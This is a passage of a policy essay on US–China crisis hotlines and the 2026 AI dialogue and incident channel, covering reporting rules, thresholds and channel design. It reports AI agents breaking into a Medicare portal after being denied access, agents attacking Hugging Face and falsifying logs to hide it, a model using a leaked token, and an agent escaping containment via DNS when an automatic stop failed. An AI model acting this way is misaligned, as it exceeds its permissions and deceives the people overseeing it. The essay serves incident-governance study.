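The US and Chinese militaries also have a counterpart to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. China suspended its meetings in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest was in Shanghai in November 2026, at the same time as a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The state-run Global Times reports that a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month.

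These meetings show that the two militaries talk when relations are good, but not that either would answer in a crisis. Even in July 2026, China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a missile test from a submarine.

### Silence as a bargaining tool

Some Chinese scholars describe the unanswered calls as deliberate policy. Wang Xue, of Nanjing University, writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure" (quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*). This makes sense in a game of chicken, because a government that doesn't take the call can't be talked into giving way, and its rival has to worry about what it will do next.

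Chinese leaders also suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks. If American commanders could count on a quick call to keep a collision from escalating, they might send more spy planes along the Chinese coast. Freeman and McFarland compare the hotline, as China sees it, to a seatbelt that lets a driver speed.

A country can also suspend a channel and later bargain over restoring it. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) reports that China has repeatedly cut off military contacts to show displeasure and later presented their return as a concession, as it did at a summit in November 2023.

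The Jamestown Foundation goes further and infers that when China does not answer, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. The 2020 call fits this, since Chinese officers feared an attack and answered. But another explanation is that Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to a foreign government without approval, so they wait for the top leaders to decide on a response, which can take days. An American official whose call goes unanswered cannot tell whether China's leaders are calm or divided, so it would be dangerous to treat silence as reassurance.

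### What the working channels had in common

The channels that kept working had four features that the US–China hotlines largely lacked:

- **Routine traffic.** Staff at the risk reduction centres send standard notices that their governments have approved in advance. A call on the Defense Telephone Link is a political event, and so is the decision to take it.
- **Narrow scope.** Naval officers could discuss how close a plane had flown without discussing Afghanistan.
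- **Named staff.** A message to a risk reduction centre reaches someone whose job is to pass it on. In 1995 the Norwegian notice reached a ministry that did not.
- **Protection from political retaliation.** American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting when their governments had suspended all other military contacts. The protection was not complete, since the United States delayed the 1985 review by six months after the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

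These features are hard to separate from the countries involved, because most of the successes are American–Soviet and most of the failures are American–Chinese. The maritime agreement with China copied the yearly meetings and privacy of the 1972 agreement, but China still suspended it. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that it was easier to suspend because only the two defence ministries had signed it, whereas the 1972 signatories acted for their heads of government. Pedrozo points to a deeper difference, which is that the American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom to sail the world's oceans, while China objects to American surveillance near its coast however safely the ships behave.

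China's lines with other countries suggest that design matters too. At least six hotlines along the disputed border with India let local commanders talk without the 48-hour procedure. But China has left calls from the Philippines unanswered on a line set up for incidents at sea. The border lines may work because commanders on both sides want to stop a scuffle from spreading. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 will be easier to keep open if both governments fear the same accidents.

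### Do hotlines prevent escalation?

Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary in 1983, called the Moscow hotline "invaluable in major crises". This claim is hard to test. Neither government has published a full list of the times it used the line, and officials choose which messages to declassify. Nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without the hotline. Governments that agree to set one up may also be the ones already trying hardest to avoid war.

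Several crises ended peacefully without the use of a hotline. In 2001 the American ambassador negotiated the release of the spy plane's crew after 11 days. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, although Pakistan had prepared to strike back. By contrast, the Soviet Union reportedly used the line in December 1984 to warn the United States of a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland, and there is little evidence about what the warning achieved. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the risk reduction centres have worked, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

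*Call Me Maybe* suggests an experiment in which teams play out a nuclear crisis, some with a hotline and some without. Its author knew of no such study. The paper also estimates how many lives a hotline that could survive a nuclear war might save. Suppose there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and a 20% chance that such a war becomes all-out and kills a billion people instead of a million. If the hotline lowered that 20% to 19.98%, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average.

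So even a small effect could justify the cost, but its size and direction are both assumptions. If a hotline made leaders bolder and raised the 20% to 20.02%, the same calculation would give 2,000 more deaths a year.

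## The US–China dialogue and incident channel on AI

The United States and China have been trying to talk about AI since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on an incident channel. Their first attempt at talks ended after a single meeting, and the disagreement that stalled it has not been resolved.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials spoke for the United States, and a foreign ministry diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and complained that China was misusing AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips. The two sides issued separate statements and had not held a second round of talks when President Biden left office in January 2025.

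China wanted to discuss US chip controls, but the Biden administration treated them as a matter of national security and would not bargain over them. When the United States raised AI safety, China had little reason to be open about its models with a government that was trying to stop it from training better ones.

When they met in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither had to give anything up, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. They set up no way to check that the promise was kept.

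### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), had asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, but the agreement the ministry announced was still procedural.

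The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeats a July Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's return visit, and would be the first on AI under the Trump administration. They began in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end.

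China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that Bessent and He, who already led the trade talks, had agreed to set up an AI dialogue within the same framework and had held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

The people in charge of this arrangement are senior and meet often, which is its one clear advantage over Geneva. But it ties AI safety to tariffs, so the dialogue lacks the narrow scope that helped the American–Soviet naval reviews survive. A quarrel over rare earths or soybeans could now interrupt the talks on AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the two countries have extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November, so it runs out in January 2027.

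Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi, speaking at the White House, stressed keeping AI under human control (both quoted in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that included the agreement.

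### The two September texts

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its own version on Saturday 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical passages, each three sentences long.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
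| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The commerce ministry reported that the first session had already taken place, though some news outlets missed this. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, for instance, describes the November session as the inaugural one. If the ministry is right, the difference between "established" and "establishment" hardly matters. The difference between "by" and "in" November matters even less, because the ministry gave the deadline as the end of the month.

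The two governments have a small disagreement over what to call AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, including systems far weaker than the ones researchers call superintelligent. According to the fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the term. China has not confirmed this. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested further discussion. Chinese officials have continued to write "AI".

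For now, each side knows what the other means. But if a future American official took "SI incident" literally, the channel would not cover an attack by an ordinary AI agent that shut down a hospital. Neither text defines "incident", and adding a definition would remove the problem.

Although the two texts differ, in both the governments agreed to "exchange views" and to set up a channel. Neither government promised to warn the other of anything, so one that learned of a dangerous incident and kept quiet about it would not be breaking the September agreement as published. Neither text mentions tests, the speed of development, or any means of checking what the other side reports.

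### Shenzhen and the missing session

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than six weeks after the summit, the channel was apparently not ready. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports him as saying that the two countries were still establishing it.

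Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should not authorize major military operations by itself, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

If both governments meant this, it would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. That account does not mention limits on military systems. The public evidence for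 the agreement is therefore an American official's summary of a conversation, which Chinese officials have neither contradicted nor repeated.

Bessent's two formulations also differ from each other in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover choosing which drone images an analyst sees first, while "major military operations" could leave thousands of smaller strikes to software. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve a whole operation at once. People could also be involved in every decision but leave the actual choice to the machine. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless someone defines which decisions must stay in human hands.

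The next session of the AI dialogue was supposed to follow within days. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were working out the agenda and the list of participants. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place. A Korea Times article of 3 December, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), lists many recent contacts between the two governments but doesn't mention the session. The article is mostly about the armed forces, so the omission is only weak evidence that the session was delayed.

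The two governments remained in contact more generally. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. Their militaries were negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials were slowing the talks. These talks are separate from the AI dialogue. At a security forum in Beijing in September, an American defence researcher argued that the two militaries should also discuss AI, especially its use in nuclear command (reported in UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*). His argument was reasonable, since trade negotiators are poorly placed to decide what military officers may delegate to a computer.

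### What the governments have not published

The governments have agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The main gaps are these:

- **The threshold for a warning.** Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The governments have not published a common definition.
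- **The staff.** Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but nobody has named an office that would take a call at three in the morning.
- **What follows an alert.** The country that receives a warning may want to ask questions, and the sender may not want to answer them. Neither government has explained what either would owe the other.
- **What companies must report.** A government can warn only of incidents it hears about, and the September texts don't mention companies.

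Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different kinds of incident in mind for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the break-in would have met Triolo's standard but might not have met Chan's.

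Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, officials in Washington or Beijing could learn of an incident from the other side or from the news.

Some of the missing details may exist but not be public. Governments often keep the workings of crisis channels confidential, and Triolo expects this one to last only if it protects sensitive information. But any reporting rule for companies will have to become public, because they can't follow a rule they don't know about.

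### What is the dialogue for?

Bessent argues that the two countries can compete over AI and still manage its dangers together. In the November speech he wanted them to show that they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Yeni Şafak reports that he has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are sensible places to start, because both governments lose if a criminal gang gets help with a biological weapon, and neither has much to gain by misleading the other about that threat.

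Bessent's two aims conflict, however. He also argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A detailed warning about an American model might show China how capable that model is, so the official responsible for the warning channel has a reason to keep the warnings vague.

Others in Washington want the talks to stay narrow. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). Trump opposes rules that might "control or stifle" AI, though he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has low expectations because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he told a panel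 that the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

A dialogue limited to crisis management would do little about the race itself. Even if the two governments ran an incident line perfectly, their companies could still cut back on testing to stay ahead, which would create more incidents for the line to handle.

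The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's "best practices" for testing are a step in that direction, although exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to adopt them.

Beijing has been more welcoming to the dialogue than the White House has, at least in public. A foreign ministry spokesman called it part of a stable relationship between the two countries but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In September, Xi proposed that the two sides continue the dialogue and jointly guard against malicious use of AI.

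Chinese interest in safety does not extend to going slower. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays on 30 November that called for more caution in developing AI, and Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong that same week. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports three of their views:

- Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.
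- Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, would treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory reporting of incidents.
- Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, thinks AI systems have already begun to help improve themselves, but prefers checking how models behave to slowing their development.

These are advisers and academics who do not speak for the Chinese government, but their views are a guide to its policy. Their proposals would still suit the incident channel well. The compulsory reporting Gong proposes is what Triolo thinks both countries need first. Gao's worry about systems that change their own goals is close to what American researchers mean by loss of control. The two countries could agree on these points without either accepting the other's view of how fast to develop AI.

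People on each side suspect the other of using safety as a trick, which stands in the way of dialogue. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's international studies institute, warned in September that American proposals for talks might be another way to delay Chinese AI, and that China "must be very careful". He also said that the two countries should discuss the risks and consider drawing up rules. Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing. Trump dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

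The two sides can't both be right about who benefits from the warnings, but each has reason to be cautious, because a country can warn of danger without giving anything up. Wu indicated what would change his mind when he said he had seen no sign of the United States itself slowing down. A slowdown would be more credible than a warning because it would require a sacrifice, but American officials have ruled it out for now.

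Some American demands give Chinese officials more reason for suspicion. Before the summit, Asia Times expected the top of the agenda to include both the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property, which is more a complaint about Chinese companies than a shared danger. Amodei wants China to cooperate on limits to AI development, but he also wants to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. A country can consistently want both safety and a lead, but to Beijing this looks like a request to help keep China in second place. If Chinese officials conclude that the talks exist mainly to constrain them, they can stop attending, as they did after Geneva.

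The obvious thing for the United States to offer would be chips. American supporters of export controls reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, because China could break the promises and keep using the chips, and the United States might never find out. The objection is strong as long as nobody can check the promises. It also leaves American negotiators with little to offer on the subject China raised in Geneva.

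The administration has kept the two matters apart. It allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip, under licence, but Bessent told CNBC that they were ordering few of them, so offering more would probably win few concessions. The computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad would give the United States more to bargain with, since it could have that access cut off if China broke a promise. The Commerce Department has recently tightened the rules on these rentals as well.

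## How an AI incident warning would travel between governments

Before one government can warn another about an AI incident, someone at a company has to notice the incident and report it to officials at home, and those officials have to decide whether to tell anyone abroad. Someone in the foreign government then has to read the message, judge it and reply. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would speed up only the exchange between the two governments.

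### A warning that took 89 days

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines in Australia. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some of the data, the agent broke into the portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

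The Australian government didn't notice the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox for security reports. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the delay, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The email reached Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

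At least 44 of the 89 days passed before OpenAI found the intrusion, between 10 and 40 while it checked the facts, and five after it sent the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers officials' emails and texts, which show delays inside the government too. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have saved few of those days, and OpenAI wrote to Canberra directly anyway.

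The damage was minor. If the agent had cut off the electricity, people would have noticed at once but would not have known that an AI agent had done it.

### Noticing the incident

A company that runs a model on its own computers has the best evidence of what the model did. Since August 2026, OpenAI has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

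The victim may still notice an incident first. Hugging Face detected and announced the July break-in without knowing whose agent was responsible. About a week later, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in.

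A foreign government can also be the first to find a problem. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model had taken two unauthorized actions, OpenAI reports. The model used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it made a server inside the test environment reachable from the open internet.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to report them. This is true of models that run on the developer's computers, but when anyone can download a model, other people see most dangers before the developer does. If someone in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model and it attacks a bank, the developer has no logs of the attack, so the Chinese government can't warn anyone.

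A national office therefore needs reports from victims and testers as well as developers. Aviation also draws reports from several sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of aircraft hitting birds and other animals in the United States, in which most reports came through one central system but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

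### What companies must tell their own government

The laws that oblige companies to report incidents differ a great deal.

| Place | What a company must report | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Mostly incidents that have already caused harm, but also a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
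| New York (RAISE Act) | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| European Union (AI Act and its code of practice) | Deaths, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China (AI rules) | Illegal content, including harmful deepfakes | "Timely", in the rules on deepfakes |
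| China (general cybersecurity rules) | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists stolen models and loss of control among the incidents that California makes companies report. As Gomez and colleagues read the law, though, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm in nearly every case. By the time a company can prove harm, it is usually too late for a warning.

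The reports may also go to the wrong office. Companies in California report to the state's emergency services agency, which may pass the reports to Washington but doesn't have to, so an official in charge of a line to Beijing could be the last to hear about an incident.

Chinese AI rules mainly govern the content that models produce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes how deepfake services must remove harmful material and report it to the Cyberspace Administration. China's general cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines than the American and European AI laws in the table, but they apply to the operator of the damaged network. If an American developer's AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, the company would have to tell its government within an hour, while the developer would have at least a day to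 report the attack.

Reporting deadlines elsewhere are hard to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 27 provisions on serious incidents, some of which set no deadline. India applies an existing six-hour rule to AI-assisted hacking. Under South Korean guidance, financial firms should report as soon as they are worried that an incident may occur.

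Public disclosure fills some of the information gaps, but only for American companies. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese officials can already read a good deal about American incidents, so the United States would learn more from a working channel than China would.

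### Deciding what is serious enough

The home government now has a report and must decide whether it concerns other countries. Governments have no agreed definition of an AI incident to guide that decision. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. That definition is sensible for a catalogue but far too broad for an urgent warning.

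| Source | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour |
| California's figures for a catastrophe | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
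| Gomez and colleagues | Stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, or loss of control, with or without harm; other incidents if they are severe and need containing across borders |

The bilateral proposal's loss threshold of $200,000 would cover many ordinary frauds, so officials would soon stop reading the messages. California's threshold of $1 billion would miss an attack that cut off a city's power for an afternoon. EU rules for banks avoid both extremes by combining several smaller measures, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. Banks must also add up related incidents with the same cause, which helps when an AI agent does a little damage in many places.

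The bilateral proposal gives governments 48 hours from the time of the incident. In the Medicare case, that deadline would have expired on 20 June, about six weeks before OpenAI could have known about the incident. It would be fairer to start the countdown when the incident is discovered. The countdown should not depend on completing an investigation, because a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly.

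Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison. It did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. When a case involves a poison or a virus, a government that waits for such confirmation may warn its neighbours too late. The researchers applied their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

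Some harms develop slowly, with no clear moment to send a warning. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Karson and Koh rightly leave slow-moving problems out of a line meant for emergencies. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such problems continuously and raising an alert when their rate rises abnormally.

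### A real test of the thresholds

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that should have had no live internet access reached the internet through the Domain Name System, which turns website names into addresses. It asked an outside chatbot a test question, got an answer, and then asked 18 more questions to help with its task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the agent ran for about another two and a half hours.

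OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new barriers that cut whole computing clusters off from the internet.

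The criteria differ on whether Washington should have warned Beijing. Nobody was in danger, so the incident falls outside Karson and Koh's definition. It would meet the bilateral proposal's $200,000 threshold only if the cost of the pause counted as a loss. California's rule on deception might apply, but it's arguable whether an agent that bypasses a network filter is deceiving its developer. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, loss of developer control requires an immediate international response, which seems excessive here because the agent was asking a chatbot for clues.

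The incident was a near miss. The most useful lesson for other developers was that an automatic stop had failed, and that lesson could wait a few days. It should be shared through a routine exchange, which is one reason to have such exchanges as well as an emergency line. OpenAI published a report within a week, so Chinese officials could read it, but another company might have disclosed nothing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' arrangements, including whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses.

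### False alarms and admissions of fault

Deciding quickly whether to send a warning means more false alarms. Suppose companies send a national office 200 reports a year, and four of them concern a real danger to another country. If a quick check catches 90% of the real dangers but also lets through 10% of the harmless reports, the office sends about 23 warnings, of which three or four are real. If a slower check catches the same share of real dangers but lets through only 2% of the harmless reports, the office sends seven or eight warnings, and about half are real.

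A slower check is more accurate, but the AI agent may do its damage before the check is finished. An office can therefore send an early warning labeled "unconfirmed", then confirm or withdraw it. This works only if the receiving government treats a withdrawn warning as normal rather than a scandal.

Companies and governments also keep quiet because a warning looks like an admission of fault. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few both help people learn from accidents and punish those responsible, because the fear of a fine discourages honest reports. India's planned national database of AI incidents separates learning from punishment by promising that reports will carry no penalty. Similarly, a government could warn other governments that a system built in its country is causing harm, and leave blame and compensation for later.

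An agreement could also give companies too much protection. Jose and Thomas report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026) that the Australian government is examining how its own systems missed the intrusion. ITPro adds that a task force will consider whether OpenAI broke the law. An agreement that shielded companies from such questions in return for a prompt warning would be hard to defend to the public.

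### Who would send the message

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published two designs for a US–China arrangement. In the first, Karson and Koh recommend a channel with these features:

- It is bilateral, because two parties agree more easily than many.
- It is narrow, carrying only technical facts about incidents, and staff use it routinely so that it works when they need it.
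- It is voluntary, with no enforceable duties and no advantage for one side.
- It covers dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Attacks that one government attributes to the other go elsewhere.
- Both governments formally recognize it and provide for its renewal.
- Civilian agencies run it, since military contacts are often the first to suffer in a quarrel.
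- It can later take in more subjects or more countries.

The US State Department could run the American end of the channel with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI knows the AI companies. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has close ties to the top leadership. Both ends would then have people who understand the technology, unlike the existing hotlines.

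Karson and Koh add a three-tier framework for when to use the channel and how it operates in each case. They base it on distinctions drawn by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which presented them in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

| Activity | When | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Learning and prevention |
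| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually a company tells an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | During an incident | Everyone involved talks back and forth | Containing the damage |

Treating informal warnings, formal reports and emergency response as the same thing causes trouble. If sharing a vague worry legally obliges a company to file a formal report, the company will share fewer worries. A government may also have excellent reporting rules but nobody who can help stop an attack. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" for a message between governments, because "reporting" suggests a legal obligation.

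Because the channel is voluntary, governments can easily agree to it but can also ignore it. It should work for a stolen model, when both governments want help finding it. It is weakest when disclosing an incident would be embarrassing and the other side might never find out. Karson and Koh also argue that the two governments should start before their domestic reporting rules are complete, because finishing them could take too long. That is reasonable if companies cooperate informally, but otherwise the office will have little to send.

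In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. establishing procedures for notification
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* mentions as a weakness that the planned alert system doesn't involve the companies. Including industry representatives would help with this. The model for the dialogue is less reassuring, because it is the US-China maritime agreement, whose meetings China suspended in 2022.

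### What the message would contain

The bilateral proposal calls for a short summary covering the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. It also calls for a model card, a document that describes the model's design and abilities.

The common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025 could give governments a shared vocabulary. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Karson and Koh suggest basing a joint form on the framework. A form with all 29 criteria would suit a report written weeks later, but it would take too long to complete during an emergency such as an attack on a power station.

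In its first message, a government could explain what the AI system is doing, whether its operator has stopped it, how others can recognize and block it, whom they can call, and when the next message will come. The first message doesn't need to include the model card, which the US government may not want to send for an unreleased model anyway.

### Receiving it and replying

The duty officer abroad has to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. A list of the servers the agent is using is better evidence. Engineers can check it within minutes and use it to block the attack, so an attacker would not normally want to share it.

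A government could also misuse the line. It might send a false warning to make its rival shut down a network, or ask anxious questions to find out how much the rival has detected. It might describe a real attack as a malfunction to delay retaliation. Karson and Koh's exclusion of hostile attacks gives little protection, because the targeted government won't know at first whether an incident was deliberate. Keeping to facts the other side can check would limit the damage, as would later comparing each message with the logs, but neither would stop a government that needed to deceive its rival only once.

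The reply should at least confirm receipt and name someone who can discuss the technical details. It might also report what the attack looks like from the victim's side, which the developer can't see. But telling a foreign government which defences failed may expose other weaknesses, so the recipient has its own reasons to say little.

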